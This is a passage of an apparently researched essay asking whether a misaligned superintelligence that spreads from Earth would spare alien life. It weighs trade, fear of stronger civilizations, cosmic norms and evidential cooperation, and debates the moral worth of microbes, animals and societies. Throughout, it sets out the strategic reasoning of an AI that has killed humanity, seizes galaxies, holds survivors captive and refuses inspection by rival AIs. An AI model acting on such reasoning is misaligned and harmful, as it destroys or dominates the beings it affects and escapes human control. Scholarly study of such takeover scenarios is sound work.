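A weak preference about living things would also have to be a preference for keeping the life that already exists. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expects it to build an optimized copy instead of keeping the originals. He compares this with people who want to preserve nature but might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. Similarly, an AI that valued complicated chemistry might replace an alien ocean with one it liked better. Creatures that can suffer might be better off if the AI did not care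 about them at all. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay worries that an AI could take an interest in living things and keep them in terrible conditions, which would be worse than death.

A preference for sparing life would also have to last. According to a comment on *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice*, competition among AIs is especially likely to wear away very small amounts of caring before the winners learn to coordinate. Drescher notes that solar collectors fail and drift, so the AI would have to keep them from blocking a planet's daylight for as long as the swarm existed.

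### Alien life as information

An indifferent AI might spare aliens because it could learn from them. A second origin of life would show how evolution proceeds from a different start, and what sorts of minds and values it tends to produce. Drescher argues that an AI would want to know this before it traded or fought with rivals, and might simulate whole evolutionary histories to find out.

An AI could run those simulations instead of watching a real planet. Drescher estimates that a swarm using all of the Sun's output could simulate 500 million years of animal evolution, down to single neurons, in about three weeks. Sunlight for a real planet over the same period would take about 12 weeks of the star's output (4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 500 million years ≈ 0.23 years). The simulation would use less energy and finish about 500 million years sooner. If the AI needed to follow individual molecules, however,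 one run would take some 30 million years and over 100 million times as much energy as the living planet. An AI that wanted fine detail and could wait would have a good reason to leave the planet alone.

The AI could collect much of what it wanted to know fairly quickly. It could sequence the microbes, scan the animals, copy any libraries and then take the planet apart. Its records would lack only the planet's future. Each additional planet would also teach it less. If all the habitable planets in Vallstrom's simulation had life, the Milky Way would contain about 750 million biospheres, and few of them would be worth keeping for science. An AI that valued information would therefore have the most reason to spare life where life is rare. That reason applies to microbes as well as societies, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to treat its specimens well, and some experiments might be cruel.

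### Fear of a stronger civilization

An AI that had just left Earth could not know whether anyone more powerful existed. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay estimates that the AI might need millions of years to be sure it had no peers within reach. Until then, having killed its makers could put it at a disadvantage, because a civilization that found out would be slower to trust it.

Some people develop this into an argument that a superintelligence would preserve its progenitors, the species that built it. Destroying them would be irreversible, whereas an AI that spared them could still change course later. Another AI elsewhere may still be loyal to its makers, and might punish or shun an AI that had killed its own. The AI might also be in a simulation run by more advanced beings to see how it behaves. The argument works even if no such beings exist, as long as the AI can't rule them out.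 Even its supporters expect the AI to spare its progenitors only temporarily and conditionally.

The argument may be stronger for aliens than for the AI's makers, because an alien observer has more to fear from an AI that destroys alien societies than from one that turned on its creators. Finding one inhabited planet would also suggest that life is common, which should make the AI more cautious when it decides what to do with that planet. *Game theory effect of potential alien civilizations on AI* adds that a long history of two societies living side by side is the best evidence of trustworthiness, since a newcomer cannot produce it quickly. The stronger society would lose that evidence if it destroyed the weaker one.

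The AI would compare two quantities. Let c be the share of its resources that sparing life costs, p the probability that destroying life would bring punishment, and L the share it would then lose. Sparing pays if

pL > c.

If punishment meant losing everything, L would be 1, and with c at 1.4 × 10⁻¹², any p above about one in 700 billion would be enough to justify restraint. But p has to be what remains after the AI subtracts the chance that observers would respect ruthlessness or take restraint as a sign that it was easy to exploit. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay makes roughly this objection. Nobody knows how to estimate such probabilities to within a trillionth, so although the AI would give up very little by sparing inhabited worlds, that doesn't show that sparing them is the safer choice.

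Sparing life is also a weak signal of kindness unless the AI gives up much more than it has to, since a ruthless AI could otherwise do the same just as easily. Distant observers may also be unable to tell a thriving society from a faked one. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds directly, in which case they would learn little more from how each had treated the weak. But an AI might refuse inspection because it would expose its weaknesses to another AI that could be stronger.

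Caution would mainly lead the AI to spare technological societies, because others might notice and care if they disappeared. The AI would spare microbes only if it thought somebody powerful valued them.

### Trade with distant civilizations

A society near the AI would have little to sell it. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, and some people infer that a superintelligence would trade with humans. Yudkowsky answers that the theorem assumes both parties go on existing. After cars arrived, it was no longer profitable to keep every horse, and an AI might get more from a planet's sunlight than the planet's inhabitants could ever produce with it. Soares expects an AI to take a trading partner apart once it can use the partner's atoms to make a better one.

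A more promising reason for the AI to preserve aliens is that a distant civilization might buy them. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares the AI to someone who inherits a work of art. Storing it costs a dollar a year, and there is a small chance that a collector will one day pay a lot for it. Even if most civilizations don't care about a particular species, one of them might. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store human minds and sell them to aliens, and it could do the same with the inhabitants of another planet.

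If the nearest buyer is more than 100 million light-years away, as Soares and Bensinger's estimate implies, the AI might have to wait 100 million years or more to be paid. A comment on *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens that do not exist yet* says the effect of such distances depends on how the AI discounts time. At a discount rate r, a payment due in T years is worth e^(−rT) of its face value now. If the rate is one part in a million per year, a payment due in 100 million years is worth e⁻¹⁰⁰ of its face value, or practically nothing. If the rate is one part in a billion, the payment is worth 90%. An AI that sets out for other galaxies presumably cares about the distant future, so the wait may not deter it.

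The bigger weakness of the trade argument is that buyers may be satisfied with a recording, which takes far less energy than a living planet. For microbes, the AI might keep only genetic sequences and a description of the chemistry. Trade therefore gives the AI a reason to preserve what buyers want in whatever acceptable form takes the least energy, which may not require keeping anyone alive.

### Norms among advanced minds

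Advanced civilizations might also have rules about how to treat the weak. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a cosmic host, one or more entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They could be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, gods, or the operators of a simulation we live in. His reason is that a cosmic host could exist in many separate ways. For example, the universe could be infinite and contain infinitely many advanced civilizations.

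The members of such a host might come to follow common norms, as countries follow the Geneva Conventions. Advanced societies could develop similar values as they matured. They could make agreements when they met, or each could work out what the others would do and choose accordingly. The norms might then apply in regions that no member controls, including the part of space that an AI from Earth would take.

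Bostrom is mainly interested in what people should do, and argues that any superintelligence they build should be a good cosmic citizen. A misaligned AI would understand the case for following the norms at least as well as people do. He expects it to follow them when that is in its own interest, but it would follow them for moral reasons only if it had moral motives, which a misaligned AI may lack.

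*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) sets out five assumptions behind Bostrom's argument. Advanced civilizations must be rational in a way that humans can reason about. Some must be able to coordinate over enormous distances, and they must have stable preferences about the universe at large. Some of those preferences must be binding on others or wise for them to follow, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

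The post also distinguishes norms from domination. Norms last because several parties expect each other to comply and can respond if one doesn't, whereas a rule that a stronger party can impose with negligible effort is domination. Microbes, animals and most technological societies could do nothing to an AI that broke a norm, so other powerful civilizations would have to enforce it for them. Those civilizations might be able to check the AI's behaviour only where their territory borders the AI's, and an inhabited planet deep inside the AI's domain could be a billion light-years from the nearest border.

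The norms would not necessarily favour life either. The post suggests they might forbid contaminating moons that have simple organisms, but this is a guess. Bostrom lists several ways a host might divide influence, including by civilization and by amount of energy. If it were divided by energy, an AI holding a billion galaxies would have far more influence than the species on one planet. He also considers whether most alignment failures might produce AIs with the same goal. A host consisting mainly of such AIs might welcome another one from Earth, however many resources it sought. Norms would most reliably protect expanding civilizations, which can defend themselves and offer something in return.

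### Whether evolution makes machine societies cooperative

Vallstrom reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any agreement between civilizations. In Vallstrom's account, morality evolved to solve problems of cooperation. A forager with surplus food gains little from eating it, but if she shares it with an unlucky neighbour, he may save her when her own luck fails. Vallstrom argues that AIs evolve in the broad sense and face the same pressure to cooperate, and that this pressure grows with wealth because each additional resource matters less to its owner.

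Under the paper's strict definition, a function f(x) has diminishing returns if it eventually grows no faster than any root of x, whether the square root, the cube root or the thousandth root. Logarithms meet this condition. If value grew with the logarithm of the number of stars, each doubling would add the same amount, and all 250 billion stars in the Milky Way would be worth only 38 times as much as the first doubling. With a square root, which does not meet the condition, the galaxy would be worth 500,000 times as much as one star. Vallstrom suggests that old machine societies have logarithmic returns and so have no incentive to colonize whole galaxies, which could explain why people see no sign of them.

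Much of the evidence comes from humans. Well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, and attitudes in many countries have become more tolerant as people have grown richer. But by the paper's figures, world output per person has risen about 1,400% since the start of the Industrial Revolution. People kept producing more even though each addition did less for their well-being. And some goals, such as calculating digits of pi, may have no diminishing returns.

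Selection could also favour the opposite trait. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that even if most of a society rejects expansion, a splinter group can launch its own probes once probes take few resources to launch, and its descendants would fill the space the others left. The AI accidents that Olson mentions could have the same effect, even if most advanced species had given up worldly gain. A single AI that had seized control would have no equals to learn cooperation from.

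If Vallstrom is right about most machine societies, an AI from Earth would probably never spread far, so it would rarely reach inhabited planets. That would protect every kind of life, but only because the AI didn't expand, and the argument would already have failed for any AI that did.

### Evidential cooperation

An AI might also spare aliens because of what its choice indicated about other AIs that it could never meet. The idea is called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. Suppose two copies of the same program sit in separate rooms, and each can pay 1 unit to give the other 3. Neither can affect what the other does. But since they run the same code, each can expect the other to choose as it does, so a copy that pays can expect to come out 2 ahead. Agents that are merely similar can reason in the same way. If paying costs c, the other's help is worth b, and choosing to pay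 raises the probability of that help by q, paying is worthwhile when

qb > c.

If the universe contains a very large number of similar agents, the terms on the left add up, so even a weak correlation could matter. *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, an explainer by Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred (2024), stresses that the parties need no physical contact. According to a comment on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, they also don't usually have to verify that their partners are cooperating, which other proposed kinds of trade without contact would require.

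Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats the problem as bargaining between parties who are unsure of each other's values and circumstances. To reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, all the cooperators have to maximize the same weighted sum of their goals:

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The parties can't negotiate the weights, so they need a solution that each would pick independently. Treutlein argues that they could use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of everyone's gains compared with having no deal. This solution can also be stable, meaning that each party's action is the best one given what that action indicates about the others.

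If a misaligned AI accepted such a bargain, it would give some weight to the goals of civilizations that value life. A weight of one billionth would be about 700 times the share of its resources needed to let light through to every inhabited planet in the table above. But according to *Implications of ECL* (Finnveden, 2023), somebody far away must also want distant young civilizations preserved more than anything else the AI could do with the same resources. A civilization that valued life might prefer the AI to use the energy to create billions of happy minds.

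Whether the AI would cooperate with strangers it cannot reach depends on how it makes decisions. An agent following causal decision theory counts only what its action causes, so those strangers' choices are irrelevant to it. Under evidential decision theory, the agent also counts what its action is evidence for. Under functional decision theory, it chooses as if it were choosing for everyone who uses the same decision procedure. Either of the last two theories could support cooperation.

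Whether an AI could gain from cooperating with a distant partner also depends on its goals. An AI that wants digits of pi computed anywhere in the universe could gain, but one that wants a high reward for itself could not, because nobody outside its reach can give it any. *Implications of ECL* warns that AIs may not have goals that extend across the universe, and may not be inclined towards this kind of cooperation by default.

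Even an AI willing to cooperate on evidential grounds would find its choices most correlated with those of agents like itself, which are probably other misaligned AIs. They might help each other produce digits or paperclips and give almost no weight to living things. Civilizations that care about life would be included only if their decisions, or those of AIs that share their values, were correlated with the misaligned AI's. Christiano believes this is enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilization. Soares says the idea has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely, though he does not give his reasons in detail there. Nobody can yet estimate the correlation, so evidential cooperation is a possible reason for an AI to spare life, but not a reliable one.

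### Rivals and lost futures

An AI might gain something by sparing a technological society, but that society could also build a rival AI. Soares argues that taking humans apart would be easier than guarding against everything they might make, and the same could be true of aliens. This threat is smallest from microbes and animals, which also have the least to trade, because microbes could not build a rival and animals could not do so for many millions of years.

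Carl Shulman, a researcher who agrees with most of Christiano's case, replied to Soares that guarding people would take few resources. Several superintelligent police for every person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. The same should be true for aliens, so an AI with even a slight reason to keep a society alive would have the resources to watch it. It would probably stop the inhabitants from building advanced AI and perhaps from leaving their planet, which would make them permanent captives, though they might be comfortable.

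If the AI left a planet alone but took the rest of the galaxy, the planet's inhabitants, or whatever evolved from its microbes, would lose the chance to settle other stars. Soares says he has not thought much about whether humanity might end up in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid, because he cares far more about losing the rest of the universe. Shulman replied that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed. Aliens could disagree about this too. A society that never wanted to leave home might lose little, but one that would have settled the Milky Way would lose all but one of its 250 billion stars.

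An AI could compensate for this by giving space away. Bostrom observes that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, and aliens with similar tastes might be content with a modest share. The Effective Altruism Forum post uses an example with one technological civilization for every hundred galaxies. If the AI left each civilization a galaxy, it would give up 1% of what it could take, which is about seven billion times what it would lose by letting sunlight through to every habitable planet.

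## The view that losing alien life might be no great loss, and the replies

An AI that took a galaxy from the aliens living there might destroy an enormous amount of value or almost none. The amount depends on what makes alien life valuable, and philosophers disagree about that even for life on Earth. Some people have reasons to think the loss would be small, or even that the universe would be better off.

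### Who or what counts

A being has moral status if people should take it into account for its own sake. *The Moral Status of Extraterrestrial Life* (Persson 2012) applied the main theories of moral status to life beyond Earth. The results ranged from strong protection for all such life, and even for lifeless environments, to no protection at all.

In *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, Sivula (2022) sorts ethical theories by what they value in itself. Anthropocentrists value only human beings, and strong biocentrists value every living thing. Weak biocentrists fall in between and might value only complex life, or only sentient life, meaning creatures that can have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Holists value whole ecosystems, and some also value lifeless planets such as Jupiter. Van Belle (2026) writes in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications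 for AGI Development* that most writers on the ethics of alien life give moral status only to sentient beings, but many also urge people to err on the side of caution.

Sivula writes about directed panspermia, which means deliberately sending microbes to lifeless planets. Much of the relevant philosophy comes from the debate over this idea, because anyone who thinks that adding a biosphere makes the universe better will probably think that destroying one makes it worse.

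A strict anthropocentrist would say that the deaths of a billion alien engineers matter only through their effects on people. If the AI had already killed everyone on Earth, those deaths wouldn't matter at all. Few people would accept this conclusion about creatures they could have talked to. The other theories mostly agree that such beings matter in themselves if they are conscious, but disagree much more about microbes.

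### Microbes

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks alien microbes have value in themselves, although he accepts that they presumably feel nothing and that nobody feels guilty about taking an antibiotic. In *The Moral Status of Alien Microbes, Plus a Thought about Artificial Life* (2022), he asks readers to imagine a distant planet that people will never interact with. He thinks it would be better for the planet to have simple life than to be sterile rock. Sivula describes a similar test by Charles Cockell, in which you have to destroy either a planet with life or one without. Cockell expects most people to destroy the lifeless one.

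Garret Merriam, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, added the conditions that no sentient being will ever come across the planet and that nothing on it will ever evolve into one. Under those conditions, he sees no more value in the living planet than in the barren one, because he thinks things can only be valuable to or for somebody. His version is a fairer test, since people who choose the living planet in the original example may be thinking of what its microbes could become. Schwitzgebel replied that well-informed, social reasoners with plenty of time to reflect would probably come to value complex systems for their own sake. Peters (2018), in *Does extraterrestrial life have intrinsic value?*, asks how anybody could ground a universal moral norm. Schwitzgebel's prediction is one possible answer, though nobody can test it yet.

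Another commenter suggested that rarity explains most of the appeal of alien life. People would treasure the first alien microbes they found and care much less about the thousandth planet covered in them. Rarity also explains why it might be fine to kill a few microbes as samples but not to wipe out all of them. Schwitzgebel agreed that rarity is part of the explanation. If so, an AI might do little harm by dismantling one microbial planet out of millions, but it would do a great deal by destroying the only other biosphere in the galaxy.

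Space agencies already behave as if alien microbes mattered. NASA changed the final course of its Galileo spacecraft to avoid even a small chance of contaminating Europa, a moon of Jupiter that may have life under its ice. Scientific American's *Astroethics and Cosmocentrism* calls such policies a kind of biocentric ethic, but an inconsistent one, since people routinely kill harmful microbes on Earth. The policies are only weak evidence that people value microbes for their own sake, because contamination would also make a moon less useful to scientists.

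Persson argues that life without moral status can still matter, either because it is useful to beings with moral status or because they value it as an end. Both reasons depend on such beings existing. If a misaligned AI killed everyone on Earth before it reached a planet with microbes, no human scientists would be left to learn from the microbes or admire them. Someone who rejects biocentrism could then regret the loss of the microbes only for the sake of other aliens, or because of what might have evolved from them.

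The astronomer Ian Crawford raises a question that brings out how much this last reason matters. At what point in Earth's past, asks Crawford (2015), in *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation*, would it have become wrong for intelligent aliens to colonize the planet? He adds that if they had, humans would probably never have evolved. He doesn't answer the question, but the theories suggest different dates:

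- A strong biocentrist would say it became wrong once there was life, at least 3.5 billion years ago.
- Someone who values only sentient beings would choose the time when animals began to feel, perhaps around 500 million years ago.
- Someone who values only beings with plans and a sense of self might say a few hundred thousand years ago.
- Someone who counts the lives a planet will later produce could object even to colonizing it before life began, since the lifeless early Earth also led to people.

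The last answer would put a huge number of barren planets off limits. Humans can also be compared with the colonists' own descendants, who might have been just as numerous and happy. Crawford then asks whether there might instead be a duty to spread life to places that have none. On that view, colonizing the early Earth could have been good, but an AI that replaced living planets with solar collectors would be doing the opposite, unless its machines counted as life.

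In *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (2016), Claudius Gros proposes sending microbes to planets that will be habitable only for a limited time. He rules out any planet that already has multicellular life. If a planet has only primitive life, he considers that the native microbes might not have enough time to evolve into anything complex, while microbes from Earth, which have already evolved further, might. Gros is therefore willing to risk a simple biosphere for a richer one, but an AI that took the planet apart would leave no biosphere at all.

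### Animals, and suffering in nature

Animals can lose more than microbes because they can feel. But some philosophers argue that most wild animals would be better off if they had never lived. Sivula presents Oscar Horta's case for this view. Horta points out that most animals are small and die before they grow up. A trout lays 200 to 6,000 eggs in a season, and a bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000. In a stable population, only about two of the offspring a pair produces in its lifetime survive to replace them. Many of the others die before they can feel anything, but a large number live just long enough to starve or be eaten.

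There are reasons to expect the same on other worlds, because the causes don't depend on conditions found only on Earth. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, whether or not they are happy, and having many offspring that mostly die is often a successful strategy. Selection also favours pain and fear because they help animals avoid danger.

Anders Sandberg, who also worked on the design for intergalactic probes, takes the worry seriously. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, he writes that a lifeless planet is at least peaceful, and that seeding it with microbes could turn it into a "suffering machine" once the microbes evolved into animals. Someone who accepts this could welcome an AI that blocked a planet's sunlight. The animals would die of cold and hunger, but the AI would prevent hundreds of millions of years of predation, disease and starvation.

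The argument works only if suffering outweighs happiness in nature, and Sivula says people still disagree about whether it does, even on Earth. The answer depends partly on when young animals start to feel, and on how a short, painful death compares with the good parts of a longer life. Nobody knows whether alien animals would have many young, and some animals on Earth, such as elephants and albatrosses, have very few.

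People also give suffering different weights. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* describes this as an exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. A future is worth protecting only if its ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds that rate. Suppose an alien biosphere has twice as much happiness as suffering. Someone who weighs the two equally would want to save it, but someone whose exchange rate is three to one would not. They could agree on every fact about the animals and still disagree about whether the AI had done any harm. Sivula adds that someone who values life itself very highly might prefer a living galaxy even if it contained more misery than joy.

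Another reply is that the animals' suffering could be ended without killing them. The philosopher David Pearce has imagined "cosmic rescue missions", which would send probes to help wild animals on other planets. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, likes the idea but doubts people would ever do it. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), he points out that environmentalists would want alien habitats left alone, and that others might not want to spend the energy unless they were planning to mine the planets anyway. He also thinks most alien life is probably more like bacteria or plants, in which case there would be little suffering for an AI to end.

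Some of the people who worry most about suffering recommend waiting. Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, call for a temporary moratorium on directed panspermia, because people can't yet predict how it would turn out and might not be able to undo it. One of them leans towards biocentrism and the other towards welfarism, the view that only the well-being of living things matters, but they agree on the moratorium. The same caution counts against destroying a biosphere, since a planet that is still alive can be helped later. But if wild animals do suffer more than they flourish, every year of waiting adds to the suffering.

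### Technological societies

According to most moral theories, killing conscious members of a technological society would be a serious wrong. Even taking what they own would be hard to defend. Ćirković (2008) argues in *Against the Empire* that if another intelligent species controls distant resources, expanding to seize them is an act of aggression and even harder to justify than seizing resources on Earth today.

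Ćirković also doubts that humans or their descendants have any right to destroy alien biospheres. He allows that survival might justify it, but denies that an advanced civilization would ever need to expand to survive. Stars turn less than 1% of their mass into energy through fusion, and the gravity of a dead star's remnant could supply at least ten times as much energy. A civilization that used its local resources efficiently could therefore last for an extremely long time at home, and so could a misaligned AI, even one that wanted other stars for calculating digits of pi.

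Some people doubt that the loss would be great, either because the aliens might not be conscious or because they might be so cruel that the universe would be better without them.

In an essay with Rob Bensinger, Nate Soares describes a time machine that performs random actions and resets time unless the universe ends up full of paperclips. From the outside, it would seem to overcome every obstacle with great skill, yet it would have no thoughts or feelings. Soares concludes that a system can be very good at getting results without being conscious. He suspects that human consciousness depended on accidents of evolution that may not have happened elsewhere. In what he acknowledges are guesses, he puts the odds that many advanced alien species are sentient, as opposed to few, at between 1 to 2 and 1 to 3, or roughly 25% to 33%, and adds that there is perhaps a one-in-four chance that his whole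 picture contains a huge mistake.

Tomasik thinks it moderately likely that most intelligent civilizations are conscious, because consciousness seems useful for planning and for understanding oneself, and may have evolved more than once on Earth. He and Soares both have evidence from only one planet. But even if only one society in four is conscious, the expected loss is a quarter of what it would be if they all were, so doubts about consciousness don't make the deaths of billions unimportant.

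Soares isn't sure that a society without feelings would be worthless. People might decide on reflection that they would rather share the universe with strange, unconscious aliens who had a long history and interesting things to say than have it empty. Someone who values only sentience would disagree, and would consider wiping out an unconscious society no worse than switching off a clever machine.

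Alien species could be cruel, since humans show that a species can be both conscious and sadistic. But an AI that killed everyone in a cruel society would kill the victims too. Soares guesses that the terrible cases are fairly rare, and that letting a randomly chosen alien species shape a region of space as it wished would be much better than leaving the region empty. He expects many results to be only mildly good, partly because he thinks many aliens may feel nothing. He also thinks many species would trade with humans only because they could not kill them.

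Soares's wild guess is that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If he is right, a misaligned AI from Earth might sometimes take space that would otherwise have gone to a misaligned AI built by aliens. The loss would then be the difference in value between the two AIs, which could be close to zero. In other cases, the loss would depend on how the AI from Earth compared with living aliens or with an AI that shared their values.

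### Whether the AI could be as valuable as the aliens

Total utilitarians judge an outcome by adding up everyone's well-being, whoever they are. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the ethics and economics of AI, argues that they have no clear reason to prefer a human civilization to one made of unaligned AIs. A total utilitarian could extend this argument to alien civilizations, though Barnett wasn't writing about them. If the AIs were happy enough, the universe might be no worse off for losing the aliens.

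Barnett thinks an advanced AI could well be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, though their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness probably evolved at least twice. Leading theories explain it as a kind of information processing, which computers might also do. Barnett also expects an AI that learns from human writing to pick up many human ideas about what is worthwhile. Even if its goals were odd, a conscious AI might enjoy achieving them, and could get the same satisfaction from making a paperclip as a person gets from buying a luxury watch.

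Soares is far more pessimistic. He guesses, with about 90% confidence, that if people produced hundreds of random, unrelated superintelligences, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. A commenter on Barnett's post argues that if an AI's power comes from its ability to pursue goals, and consciousness, joy and friendship aren't part of that ability, an AI could become extremely powerful without them. Paul Christiano, whom Barnett quotes, says that people who welcome AI successors tend to think of them as children. He finds it just as accurate to compare them to corporations, and pictures an automated PepsiCo spreading across the universe to maximize its profits.

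Another commenter made the practical objection that if people keep AI aligned for now, they can still decide later to let other kinds of minds spread, but they could not take space back from an AI that had escaped. Barnett answered that this assumes human values are the right basis for that decision. The objection also applies to aliens, since an AI that had killed them could not bring them back if its own minds turned out to be worth less than theirs.

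Barnett thinks human extinction would be bad mainly because everyone alive would die, and he says alignment is clearly valuable to anyone who cares about those people. By the same reasoning, the AI would do serious harm by killing the aliens alive when it arrived, however happy its own minds were.

### Suffering that the AI might cause

An AI that wiped out wild animals across a galaxy might still increase the total amount of suffering. Tomasik thinks an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might end the misery of alien wildlife, but a generally intelligent AI would also do science. It could experiment on sentient creatures, and the animals in its simulations of evolution might feel pain. It would need robots to run its factories and mines, and they might be sentient too. Its software might also contain what Tomasik calls suffering subroutines, which are small learning programs whose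 workings resemble pain in a brain closely enough to count as suffering.

Living planets use so little of a galaxy's energy that the AI would not have to be very cruel to make things worse. By the count that Vallstrom cites, the sunlight on all habitable planets is only 1.4 × 10⁻¹² of the Milky Way's output. Let s be the suffering on those planets per unit of sunlight, and m the suffering in the AI's machines per unit of energy. If the AI used the whole galaxy, it would increase the total whenever

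m > 1.4 × 10⁻¹² × s.

One part in 700 billion would be enough to cancel the benefit of ending all suffering in nature. The calculation does not show whether m is above zero. If Soares is right that very few AIs would be conscious, an AI that also avoided simulating sentient creatures might cause no suffering.

Uncertainty about whether the AI's machines could feel makes it harder to argue that the loss of alien life would not matter. If they can feel, they might be happy enough to make up for the loss of the aliens, but they might also suffer enormously. If they can't, the AI would end the suffering in nature but create nothing of value. Someone who counts both happiness and suffering would have to know which of these was true, and a good deal about life on the aliens' planets, before concluding that the outcome was better.

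The calculation changes if aliens would otherwise have settled the same space, since they might have caused suffering as well. Suppose the AI would cause an amount a in some region, an alien civilization would cause b, and the chance that one would have settled there is P. The AI then reduces suffering only if

a < Pb.

If the AI is about as bad as the aliens, this can't happen, because P is never more than 1. If it causes half as much suffering, P has to be above 50%. Tomasik made a similar calculation about whether people should settle space. He assumed that humane people would cause half as much suffering as random aliens, that a rogue AI would be as bad as the aliens, and that there was an even chance of losing control to something like a rogue AI. On those assumptions, expansion from Earth would reduce suffering only if aliens had more than a 75% chance of taking the space otherwise.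 In a later update on his website, Reducing Suffering, he said he wouldn't put that chance above about 70%.

Tomasik made up the inputs to illustrate the reasoning. Even with humans or their descendants in charge, he gives about a 70% chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented. He doesn't count happiness in that estimate, so someone who cares about both happiness and suffering could accept it and still want people to settle space.

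Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that many value systems would consider some outcomes full of suffering as bad as extinction or worse. If an AI produced such an outcome, the death of the aliens might not be the worst harm it caused.

### Existing lives and possible lives

An AI that takes empty space prevents lives that would have begun later, which nobody ever exists to miss, whereas killing ends the life of someone who already has plans and relationships. How bad it is to prevent those later lives depends on whether extra lives make the world better. Sivula lists three positions: more life is always better, each addition is worth less than the one before, or additional life makes the world neither better nor worse.

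To see how far apart these are, imagine a planet like Earth with ten billion inhabitants whose descendants would have filled a galaxy of 250 billion stars. The planet catches 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its star's light. If every star were like the Sun and the settlers used all of the light as efficiently as people at home, the population would grow by a factor of

250 billion / (4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁰.

Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, so the real figure might be about ten times lower, but this would hardly affect the comparison.

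| View of additional lives | Value of the lost galaxy, compared with the lives already on the planet |
|---|---|
| Every life adds the same amount | 5.6 × 10²⁰ times as much |
| Every doubling of the population adds the same amount | About twice as much |
| Additional lives add nothing | None |

The middle row comes from counting doublings. Growing from one inhabitant to ten billion takes about 33 doublings, and filling the galaxy takes another 69.

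For someone who adds up all possible welfare, the lost galaxy matters so much more than the deaths that ordinary doubts don't change the conclusion. Even if the society had only a one-in-a-million chance of ever leaving home, and a possible life counted for a billionth as much as an existing one, the lost future would still matter about 560,000 times as much as all the deaths. On this view, an AI that left the planet unharmed but took everything around it would do nearly all of the damage. Displacing an expanding civilization would be among the worst things it could do, even if nobody died. This assumes that the settlers' lives would have been good overall. If they would have contained more suffering than happiness, losing the galaxy would be an enormous benefit by the same calculation.

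On a rights-based view, killing the members of a quiet society is far worse than taking space that an expanding one would have settled. The members have a right not to be killed, while people who will never exist have no rights for the AI to violate. Ćirković's charge of aggression covers resources that another species already controls, but a galaxy that nobody has reached may not belong to anyone. Someone who cares only about existing individuals would agree, but might count the disappointment of living aliens who had hoped to settle the space.

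Destroying a planet with only microbes does no harm if only existing sentient beings matter. But if possible lives count as much as existing ones, it might be worse than killing a society that would never have left its planet, because the microbes could have had descendants who settled a galaxy.

Each approach has consequences that many people find hard to accept. Sivula points out that if additional lives add nothing, a world where life ends in 6,000 years is as good as one where it lasts for six billion years. If only the total matters, the AI would be right to kill ten billion happy aliens whenever it could use their sunlight to support slightly more happiness in its own machines.

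A total utilitarian who is unsure whether the machines can feel has a good reason to reject that trade. Killing the aliens for their sunlight would increase the energy the AI gets from the star by less than a billionth, and if the machines feel nothing, it would destroy the only happiness in the system.

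## How common alien life is

An AI from Earth could harm only aliens it could reach, and nobody knows whether any exist. Microbes could live on billions of worlds even if no civilization had ever spread beyond its own star, so it helps to consider separately how common quiet life and expanding civilizations are. Astronomers can look for chemical traces of quiet life only on fairly nearby worlds, but they might notice an expanding civilization in a distant galaxy. The Fermi observation, that people see no sign of alien civilizations, is therefore stronger evidence about expanding civilizations than about quiet life.

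### Possible signs of life on Mars and exoplanets

The best candidate for a trace of life on Mars is a sample that NASA's Perseverance rover drilled from a rock called Cheyava Falls, in an ancient riverbed in Jezero Crater. NASA JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025) still ranked it first among the mission's finds after scientists had studied the data for a year. The rock is a mudstone containing organic carbon. Stony Brook Medicine's *Martian Mudstone Evidence from the Perseverance Rover Is a Potential Biosignature* (2025) describes small dark nodules in the rock and rings with dark rims and bleached centres. On Earth, microbes that live off reactions between organic matter and minerals can leave similar patterns. But Astronomy's *NASA announces strongest evidence yet for ancient life on Mars* (2025) reports that the claim of ancient life is still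 far from proven.

In June 2026, scientists reported that the rover's laser instrument had found large, complex carbon molecules in Cheyava Falls and another mudstone nearby. Eos' *Perseverance Spots Organic Matter on Mars* explains that such molecules can form with or without life. Only samples returned to Earth can settle where the carbon came from, according to *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* (Inyama, 2026).

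If life began separately on Mars and Earth, it is probably common throughout the galaxy, because it would have begun twice around one ordinary star. Finding microbes on Mars would not be enough to show this. Rocks have travelled between the two planets and may have carried microbes with them, so life might have begun only once and spread.

Claims about life on planets around other stars are weaker. In April 2025, a team led by the astronomer Nikku Madhusudhan reported hints of dimethyl sulfide, a gas that living things produce on Earth, in the atmosphere of the planet K2-18 b, about 124 light-years away. Other teams reanalysed the data that year and found no convincing evidence of the gas.

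### What life's early start on Earth shows

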